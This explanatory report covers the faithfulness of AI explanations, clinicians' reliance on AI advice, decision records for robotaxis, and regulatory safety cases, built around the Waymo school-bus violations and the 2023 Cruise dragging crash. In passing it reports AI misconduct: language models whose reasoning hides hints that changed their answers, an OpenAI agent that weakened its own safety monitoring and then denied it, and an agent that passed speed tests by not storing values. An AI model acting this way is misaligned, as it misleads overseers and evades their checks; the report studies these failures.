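In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit on driving models. For the text edits, another language model reversed the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and the researchers fed the edited text back with the same camera images. They measured the average distance between the new path and the original, then subtracted the distance that a harmless paraphrase produced. They also blanked the cameras to show how far the path moves when the model cannot see the road.

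| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path went the way the text stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AutoVLA** | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| **Alpamayo-R1** | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| **Alpamayo-1.5** | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| **ORION** (on other scenes) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few to judge |

AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agreed about left and right, and in a second set of scenes they agreed in 187 of 202. But reversing the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did. The model also receives a driving instruction, so the text and path may agree because both follow it. An engineer who checked only for agreement would have trusted these explanations too much.

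Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the reverse. Its path responded to the content of the rewritten text, but only about a fifth as much as it did to blanked cameras. When the researchers changed nothing, the path went in the direction its text stated less than half the time. That figure may understate the agreement, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended, and the text sometimes describes a small nudge within a lane. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still finish to the right of where it started.

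Weak dependence on the text limits what an investigator can learn from it afterwards, but it isn't a driving fault in itself. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras.

For the scene edits, Manalu and colleagues erased an object mentioned in the text, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera view. They prepared 425 edits across three models. Encouragingly, the new text never cited the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. In one Alpamayo-1.5 scene, the stated plan switched from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but the path barely changed.

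A model can also plan well and answer badly about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if the scene changed. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned path (−0.1). The model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, so the result is mainly a reason not to substitute one score for the other.

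Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect across hundreds of scenes, which is better evidence of how this model usually behaves.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test a language model's written reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights.

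Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and a faithful account would mention the hint. A second language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 such cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key 79 percent of the time, but acknowledged claims that they had chosen the same answer before only 36 percent of the time.

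DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test, almost double its 2025 result. Young suggests that plainer hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as acknowledging a hint explain the gap. Scoring the same answers by a different method also raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A company that quotes a single faithfulness percentage should therefore have to publish the hints and scoring rules with it.

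Many of these models write a long working text before a short answer, and the user may see only the answer. Young's keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working texts and 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A keyword search is a crude measure, and a short answer naturally leaves things out, but an operator who reads only the answer could miss most of these influences. Developers should keep the working text for investigators even when it is too long for an operator to read.

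Explanations can also stress a factor that made little difference. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, for example in a hospital. Tafveez then changed one factor at a time in cases selected because the change might matter:

- Mentioning a named report, in place of scattered background records, reversed between 48 and 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model. The new explanations mentioned the change in only 20 to 68 percent of cases.
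- Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70 percent reversed 30 percent of Sonnet 4.6's decisions. Its explanations cited the higher probability more than 90 percent of the time.

Because Tafveez selected the cases, these figures show that a factor can change a decision, but they don't measure how often it does. The first edit also reworded the description of the risk, so the report's name may not account for the whole effect. Even so, a supervisor who relied on Sonnet's explanations would expect probability to matter more than it did.

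An agent's statements about its own conduct can be outright false. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or labelled features could help identify the causes of its behaviour. They asked a second model to predict, with and without each tool, whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools often described both the prompt feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. An engineer who has the original software and a recording of its inputs can instead edit the input, rerun the software and see whether the behaviour changes.

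### Measuring whether people decide better

Researchers can measure the value of an explanation by asking people to predict what the system will do next. For example, an operator who has been told why a driverless car waited behind a bus might be asked whether the car would pass if the man in front of the bus came back into view. If operators who saw the explanation predicted better than people who didn't, this would show that their mental model had improved. An operator could still predict a bad decision correctly and fail to prevent it.

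Researchers can measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking participants what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next. This is a stricter test than the self-ratings Wang and colleagues collected in their driving simulator.

The measure closest to safety is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a clinician can harm a patient by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice. A study therefore has to report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

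In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the system advises correctly in 900, and accepting a wrong output does 20 times as much damage as overriding a right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outputs accepted** | 850 | 890 |
| **Right outputs overridden** | 50 | 10 |
| **Wrong outputs accepted** | 60 | 85 |
| **Wrong outputs overridden** | 40 | 15 |
| **Correct outcomes** | 850 + 40 = 890 | 890 + 15 = 905 |
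| **Total cost** | (60 × 20) + (50 × 1) = 1,250 | (85 × 20) + (10 × 1) = 1,710 |

The explanations made people agree with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Most of its outputs were right, so accuracy rose, but people caught only 15 of its 100 errors instead of 40. The total cost rose by 37 percent.

Explanations prevented 40 needless overrides and let through 25 more errors. They would therefore reduce total harm only if accepting an error did less than 1.6 times (40 ÷ 25) as much harm as a needless override. That might be true of software that sorts hospital mail, but not of software that decides whether to drive past a school bus.

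Judging by accuracy also undervalues the people who check the system. With nobody checking, the system would have been right 900 times, more than the 890 correct outcomes when people checked it without explanations. But all 100 of its errors would have gone through, at a cost of 2,000.

### What clinicians did with explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a test of whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

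Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided performance when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This revealed the model's fault but failed to warn clinicians, perhaps because a highlighted patch of bone looks like a technical detail unless the reader asks why bone should matter.

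Later studies have also found little benefit from adding explanations to advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

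He and colleagues tested their insulin explanations on eight clinicians, who chose doses for 40 cases. The clinicians' average error, compared with an expert panel, was 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The improvement from the explanation was again not significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. All eight worked through the same cases under the three conditions in the same order, so practice could account for some of the gain, despite gaps of at least a week.

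The researchers then shuffled the explanations in ten cases, so that the stated factors no longer matched their effects. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The test was small and its score mixed accuracy with confidence, but it suggests that people use the content of an explanation, so a faulty one can do harm.

Changing an explanation's format may affect people's feelings more than their decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. Trust, workload and time all varied with the format, and the doctors trusted highlighted text most. Diagnostic accuracy did not vary significantly, but it was 97.5 percent with a more reliable AI and 95.5 percent with a less reliable one, which left little room for any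 format to improve it. Every trial included an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations helped at all.

Errors in the advice itself have a more consistent effect. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5 percent of the time when the software was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the software's accuracy.

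*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations helped clinicians accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The same review links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure. A developer can't assume either result for a new product, and has to test the actual explanation on the people who will use it.

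### A test plan

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* shows how a test can miss the main danger, which is that an explanation persuades people to follow wrong advice. Explanations improved accuracy in the study, but all the advice was correct, so an explanation could have passed just by persuading people to agree.

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to add the software's own estimate and a written reason to its requests for help at stopped school buses. It could test them as follows:

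1. **Check faithfulness on recordings.** Engineers erase the stop arm or the flashing lights from recorded requests and see whether the estimate changes as the written reason implies. They also reverse the reason, with a paraphrase as the control.
2. **Recruit working remote assistants.** Engineers know the software too well, and students don't know the job.
3. **Include a group without explanations.** The company assigns assistants at random to see the estimate alone, the estimate with its reason, or the estimate with a reason taken from another request. If the mismatched reasons produce the same decisions as the real ones, the assistants are responding to the presence of text and not to its content.
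4. **Use realistic failures.** Some requests should contain a confident wrong estimate with a fluent reason, such as "signals off, children have boarded" beside a bus whose stop arm is out. Recorded mistakes are better than invented ones.
5. **Recreate the time pressure.** Requests arrive at the usual rate for part of the session, then in a surge like the one in the San Francisco blackout.
6. **Score right and wrong estimates separately.** The company also records how long each answer took, and asks the assistants to predict what the car will do next.

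The failure rate is hard to set. If the estimate is wrong in one request out of ten, each assistant will have about five errors to catch in a session of 50 requests. With forty assistants, each group would face about 200 errors, enough to detect a drop in the share caught from 40 percent to 15, but probably not a drop of a few points. More errors per session would make the test cheaper but would also make the assistants more suspicious. Real errors will probably be rarer than one in ten, so the company should treat even a good result as optimistic.

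Before anyone sees the results, managers should write down how much worse it is to pass a loading bus than to wait behind an empty one, and what total of errors, weighted this way, would stop the release. If the reasons pass the faithfulness check but make assistants accept more wrong estimates, the company can leave the reasons off the assistants' screens and keep them in the log for engineers.

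## Getting information from operation back to developers

Even a careful test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Others appear once the system is in use, and somebody has to report them to the engineers who can change it. Engineers also need to know what people want the system to do before they write any software.

### Stating what people take for granted

A person fetching something from a room with a sleeping baby will move quietly even if nobody mentions the baby. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) uses this kind of example to explain why instructions that work for people fail with robots. People leave out what they expect anyone to know. Much of what they leave out is about how to reach a goal, so a developer who asks only about goals will miss it.

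Experts leave out even more, because practice has made parts of their work automatic. Leahy and Siu adapt applied cognitive task analysis, an interview method. The expert describes the job in three to six steps and says which need the most thought. The interviewer asks what knowledge the decisions depend on, and then the expert talks through a difficult case. For a robot, the interviewer also has to ask what the expert sees, feels and does physically. Developers should also watch the expert at work, since an interview won't reveal habits the expert no longer notices.

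The developers then draw up a table with people's expectations down one side and the parts of the machine along the top, and consider each combination. Sometimes the design has to break an expectation. For example, a robot that searches the most likely places first may take a route that looks inefficient. Developers can then use the table as a reminder to warn users and explain why. Leahy and Siu expect the method to reduce redesigns, but they have not tested it on a real project.

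A school bus driver might tell an interviewer, "Cars that have stopped for me stay stopped until I fold the arm in, even if they think they're in my way." Staying stopped until the arm folds in is close to what the law requires, but people rarely state the expectation that a car will do so even when it seems to be in the bus's way. Waymo's cars violated that expectation in 2025.

### Requirement gaps and model gaps

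Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe two ways in which software can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Developers write down requirements, R, which approximate what people actually intend, I. They also make assumptions about the conditions the software will meet, M, which approximate the real world, W. They revise the program, P, until an evaluator, E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

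E(P, R, M) = pass

The requirement gap is the difference between R and I. The model gap is the difference between M and W, where "model" means the assumptions about the world, not a neural network. Because the formula includes neither I nor W, a mathematical proof that the program meets its requirements cannot close either gap.

In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated them instead. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever value a user supplies. There was also a model gap, because the test values were predictable and real users store arbitrary ones. More realistic test values would not have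 supplied the missing requirement.

Another gap, the evaluation gap, occurs when tests miss a violation of a written requirement under conditions the developers did consider. Better tests or a proof can close this gap.

Waymo's school-bus fault shows how hard it can be to tell these gaps apart. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. An August 20, 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

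This looks like a requirement gap caused by conflict, in which two sensible requirements clash and nobody has ranked them. But Waymo may have ranked them and then failed to test the new release with enough loading buses, which would be an evaluation gap. The recall report does not show which happened. Fixing the requirement gap would mean deciding which requirement takes priority, while the evaluation gap would need only more testing.

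Krentsel and colleagues argue that in a changing world nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. People often discover what they want only when they see the software do something else. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent pays out a four-figure refund. They therefore propose a second loop around development, in which people use evidence from operation to revise the requirements, assumptions or tests, and engineers then revise the program.

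### A record of one decision

Developers need a record detailed enough to show what went wrong. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a useful starting point. For each incident, the agency asked for the software version, the time of any request for remote help, and video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it. It also asked for the car's planned paths, its predictions of other road users' movements, and a brief explanation of its decision. A record for engineers should add the alternatives that the software rejected and its level of certainty.

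In this invented record, a car has stopped facing a school bus. Its planner assigns a fixed penalty of 25 to driving on. The penalty for waiting is 60 times the probability that the car is blocking the bus.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Time** | 07:41:12.6 |
| **Software version** | Release B, installed nine days earlier |
| **Inputs** | Camera, radar and lidar data for the previous 30 seconds, and the map version |
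| **Uncertainty** | School bus, 0.98; stop arm out, 0.95; car is blocking the bus, 0.70 |
| **Alternatives considered** | Wait: 60 × 0.70 = 42. Drive on: 25 |
| **Action chosen** | Drive on |
| **Message sent** | To remote assistance at 07:41:11.9: "Is this car blocking the bus?" |
| **Human reply** | "No", at 07:41:17.0 |
| **Outcome** | Car passed the bus with the stop arm out; no contact; report from the bus's camera arrived six days later |

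An engineer from outside the company should be able to answer these questions from the record and a working copy of the software:

- **Did the car detect the stop arm?** Yes, with a probability of 0.95, so a better camera would not have helped.
- **Why did it move?** Driving on had the lower penalty.
- **What would have changed the decision?** The car would have waited if the probability of blocking the bus had been below 25 ÷ 60, or about 0.42.
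- **Did the new release cause the change?** The engineer can run the previous release on the same inputs. If it estimates the probability at 0.20, waiting costs only 12 and the car stays put.
- **Did a person contribute?** No. The remote assistant answered correctly, but 4.4 seconds after the car had decided to go.
- **Has this happened elsewhere?** The engineer can search all records for cars that moved while a stop arm was out, including cases that nobody reported.

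The answers suggest that engineers should correct the prediction and also forbid the car to move while the arm is out, whatever the penalties.

The record does not show who chose the numbers 60 and 25, or on what evidence. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that people can be accountable for a complex system, even though nobody will fully understand it, if they state their assumptions, keep evidence that others can inspect, make the remaining unknowns visible and assign responsibility for them. For this record, that would mean linking each penalty to the document that justifies it and to a named person who must review it after each release.

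### What existing recorders leave out

Vehicles already carry recorders, but their designers had other questions in mind.

| Recorder | What it keeps | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash event recorder**, common in ordinary cars | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags for a few seconds around a crash | What the software detected, what it considered, and any event without a crash |
| **Data storage system for automated driving**, required by a UN regulation on automated lane keeping | The times when the system switched on or off, issued a takeover request, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a serious fault | The objects around the car and the reasons for its actions |
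| **Ethical black box**, proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka in 2017 | A continuous, time-stamped record of a robot's sensor data, actions and internal decisions | The reasons inside a neural network, unless the system has some way of reporting them |

A crash event recorder saves its data when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes abruptly. None of the Waymo cars that passed school buses hit anything, so such a recorder would probably have saved nothing. The UN system mainly helps investigators establish whether the person or the software was driving, which is already known for an empty robotaxi. The ethical black box comes closest to a decision record, and the levels IEEE 7001 sets for investigators follow a similar idea. The black box would still need entries from outside the vehicle, such as what a remote assistant saw and answered.

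Even a complete log of a neural network's inputs and outputs does not identify what caused an output. Suppose the log contains the images of the bus and the estimate of 0.70. The bus's front wheels were turned slightly and its brake lights had just gone off, and either could have suggested that it was about to leave. The log contains both facts along with thousands of others, but it does not identify which of them affected the estimate.

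Data from more incidents may not help. An engineer might find that the sun was low in all of them, but school buses run mainly in the early morning and the afternoon, so a low sun would be common even if it had no effect. The engineer can find out which feature mattered in this scene with the same edit-and-rerun test that checks whether an explanation is faithful. But a plain log of inputs and outputs may lack data the test needs, such as what the software had stored from earlier images. To find out why the network had learned to react to that feature, the engineer would also have to examine the training data.

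### Tracing decisions across several agents

The cause of a problem is harder to find when several agents affect one another. Wang, Liu and colleagues studied mobile phone networks in which separate agents adjust transmitter power, share out radio capacity and set priorities (*Context Graph*, 2026). If one agent gives urgent traffic priority, another raises a transmitter's power, and an alert then reports poor service, the logs contain all three events, but their order does not show whether either action caused the alert.

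The Context Graph stores events as points with links between them. It links each decision back to the measurements and policies that prompted it, and forward to candidate effects that are physically possible. For example, a change in power can affect neighbouring areas, but a change in how one transmitter shares out its capacity affects only its own area. The system then uses a model of the radio network to estimate what would have happened without the decision. If the estimate differs enough from what did happen, the system relabels the link as causal.

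An operator can start from an alert and follow the links back. The answer separates observed facts, candidate explanations, conclusions that rest on the radio model, and questions the evidence leaves open. In a proof of concept, queries took less than a millisecond on graphs with tens of thousands of points. Each causal label depends on the radio model, so if that model is wrong, the system may label the wrong decision as the cause. This risk may be greater on a street full of people, which is probably harder to model than a radio network.

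Robotaxi developers could use the same structure to link an incident in which a car passed a school bus to the planner's decision, the prediction behind it, the software release and any reply from remote staff. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car started moving after a remote agent gave a wrong answer to the car's query about a school bus. An engineer who looked only for the fault that Waymo had corrected in November would have missed the agent's error.

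### What Waymo learned about school buses

Waymo received information about the problem from its own monitoring, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) and regulators. The dates in the table come mainly from Waymo's recall report and Austin ISD's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

| Date | Information | Response |
|---|---|---|
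| **September 22, 2025** | Waymo's monitoring records a car that slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on | Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| **October** | Waymo sees more such events; NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report | Engineers find the fault, and on October 30 a company committee approves an urgent update |
| **November 5 to 17** | More violations occur in Austin | Waymo assures the district that updates are in place, and installs the urgent update car by car |
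| **November 20** | The district reports 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's assurance | Waymo refuses the district's request to stop running at school hours |
| **December** | NHTSA sends detailed questions; the district provides buses for a test | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10 |
| **Mid-January 2026** | The district's total reaches 24 | Waymo reports "material improvement" |
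| **November 6, 2026** | NHTSA begins to review whether the remedy worked | Waymo points to a lack of recent citations |

The first part of this process worked fairly well. Waymo's monitoring caught an event that had not led to a citation, its engineers found a specific cause, and the update began to reach cars 44 days after the first known case. The recall did not change the cars, because they had all received the update by November 17.

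Waymo's assurance to the district was less satisfactory. The update did not reach every car until November 17, so the five later violations do not prove that it failed, because some may have involved cars still running the old software. But if Waymo knew on November 5 that installation would take almost two weeks, it should have given the district the completion date. The district could then have warned its drivers and judged the later violations correctly.

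The January violations are stronger evidence that the update was not enough. There were also signs of another fault besides the one in the recall report. Waymo linked 12 citations to the reported fault, in which a car stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too soon. But the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said some cars did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which would require a different repair.

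In early December, Hafezizadeh provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Testing with different buses was a sensible way to narrow a model gap. But the test didn't include impatient traffic, and Hafezizadeh counted another two or three violations afterwards.

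### The case for keeping the cars running

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo argued that its cars were safer than human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cites 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The company told Reuters reporter David Shepardson that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the violations had led to a collision, and that it was "confident" of outperforming people around school buses. According to the recall report, the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

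These figures support a serious argument against suspension. If the cars injure far fewer pedestrians, moving their passengers to human drivers for about eight hours a day might hurt more people than it protects. Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 such passes a year, according to School Transportation News.

But the comparison of injury crashes covers all kinds of driving, and school-bus stops make up so little of it that a dangerous fault there would barely affect the total. Much of the mileage in such a comparison may also come from earlier software. Koopman pointed out that if the violations were new, safe miles driven with older versions had not predicted how the cars would behave. According to the recall report, the fault it describes first appeared with the August release.

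Koopman also roughly estimated that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', which contradicts the company's claim. Neither side's figure is reliable without the number of encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car, and it would help settle the dispute more than the pedestrian figures would.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. The district's letter describes a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

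Waymo also had options short of a full suspension. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. In 2026, Waymo limited its service while it worked on other faults. It restricted freeway driving after cars had a problem with closed construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice, and tightened its weather limits because cars might enter flooded roads, according to another NHTSA notice. Waymo's decision to keep driving near school buses without any such limit is hard to justify after the update failed to stop the violations, though it could reasonably have opposed an eight-hour shutdown.

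### How to verify a fix

NHTSA's November 2026 review of the remedy covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in question came after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

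The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't show that there were no violations. The first known case did not produce a citation either. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing the car, whereas Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Schools also close for the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for violations.

A more convincing check would have five parts:

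1. Engineers run the old software on recordings of every known violation. If the suspected fault does not reproduce one of them, that violation probably has another cause.
2. They run the corrected software on the same recordings and on altered versions, with different buses, light patterns, side streets and passing traffic. Some versions should include a wrong answer from remote staff.
3. They test the correction separately from other changes. Waymo's November release also contained other improvements around school buses, so a simple comparison of before and after could not show which change had helped.
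4. The company counts encounters as well as violations, for each software version.
5. Somebody outside the company counts violations independently, for example from bus cameras.

A period without violations is stronger evidence that a fix worked when it includes more encounters. Suppose that cars meet 3,000 loading buses a week and that the old software wrongly passed one in 1,000, or three a week. If the fix did nothing, about 5 percent of weeks would still have no violations by chance. One week without a violation is therefore fairly good evidence of some improvement, but it does not show that the problem is gone.

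The company would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, which would take ten weeks, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. If cameras and observers caught only half of all violations, it would need 60,000 encounters and 20 weeks. Changing the relevant software during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier encounters, because they tested a different version.

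Children should not bear the risk while a company collects this evidence. The company can put trained safety drivers in the cars during school hours and count how often they have to stop a car from passing a school bus. Before the trial starts, the company and the school district should agree on how many bus encounters without an intervention would allow the drivers to be removed, and what would require their return.

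## Reporting to regulators before and after an accident

In addition to satisfying itself with its own tests, a company has to convince a regulator who did not design the system and sees little of its daily operation. The regulator decides before deployment whether, where and on what conditions the system may run, and decides after an accident whether it may continue. For both decisions, the regulator gets most of the facts from the company, which has the most to lose.

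### What goes into a safety case

A regulator deciding on a permit needs to know where the system will operate, which hazards the developer has considered, and what happens when something fails. It also needs to know what other people, such as remote staff and firefighters, will have to do, and what the developer has not tested. A safety case sets this out as a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions, so that a reader can challenge each part.

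This invented example concerns a robotaxi that stays where it is after a frontal collision but pulls over after a side impact.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | After a collision, the car will not injure anyone further by moving |
| **Argument** | A person hit by the front of the car may be underneath it, so the car stays still. A person hit by the side will not be underneath, so the car can clear the lane |
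| **Evidence** | The car never moved after a frontal impact in 2,000 simulated collisions and 40 track tests with dummies |
| **Assumptions** | The software can tell a frontal impact from a side impact, and nobody hit by the side ends up under the car |

The test totals are worth little if the software confuses the two kinds of impact. A regulator who reads the assumptions can ask the developer how often that happens and what the car does then. If the developer cannot answer, the regulator can require the car to stay still after every collision until a person has checked around and under it.

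Assumptions deserve this attention because they often fail in use. Garmin assumed the crew would be unable to fly, and Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX relied on pilots reacting within three seconds. For each assumption, the developer should name an event that would prove it false and a person to watch for that event.

### When developers choose the evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument, runs the tests and chooses which results to report. This can mislead a regulator even if the developer never lies. Suppose a car gets a manoeuvre wrong one time in ten. It will pass all ten tests in a set about 35 percent of the time. A developer who runs five sets has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could report only that one.

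Developers also select evidence when they decide what to test. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, reacted after a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. Some said that expecting the software to track her was an "insane hypothetical." A team that thinks this way before a crash will not test that scenario.

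A regulator can limit selective reporting by requiring developers to register their tests in advance and hand over every result. It can also choose some tests itself. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance for new United Nations rules on driverless vehicles. Assessors could choose test scenarios based on the developer's safety claims, including some outside the conditions the vehicle was designed for. Developers would also have to explain the root cause of any collision involving the system during their road tests.

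The UN rules emphasise the safety case instead of a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA plans to rely on objective tests of driving behaviour. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

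Standard tests leave a developer less room to select results, but the developer can tune the software to pass them, and no list of tests will include every crash. A safety case can cover unforeseen crashes with a broad claim, such as that the car will not move after a collision, but only if someone independent tries to disprove it. Regulators would do better to use both standard tests and safety cases. For example, an assessor could hit a dummy with the car from several unannounced angles and check whether the car moves afterwards.

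### The crash on October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. in San Francisco, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

She did leave the lane, but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. If the Cruise car had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane, it would have stopped in time. Instead it hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

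The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over. An error in its map contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software classified as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

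In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) notes that the car had requested remote help but moved without waiting for a reply. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed it to clear the lane quickly because the city had complained about stalled robotaxis. He based both papers on investigations Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. The times below come from his reconstruction.

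| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **9:29 p.m.** | Within five seconds of the impact, remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and audio while it is still pulling over |
| **9:31** | A bystander calls 911. Nothing indicates that Cruise or its contractors ever did |
| **9:37** | Emergency workers are at the scene and ask the remote staff, through the car's voice link, to keep it still |
| **9:49** | Cruise's incident team labels the crash a minor collision |
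| **10:17** | Contractors at the scene note that the car moved after the impact, and see blood and skin on the road |
| **11:31** | Cruise raises the crash to its highest severity level |
| **3:45 a.m.** | A message to the crisis team states that the car moved forward with the pedestrian underneath |

Koopman concludes that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. No one at the remote centre passed this on to the crisis team, which took more than six hours to establish it from the centre's data. The remote staff were contractors, and Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise spoke to those who had handled the car until weeks later.

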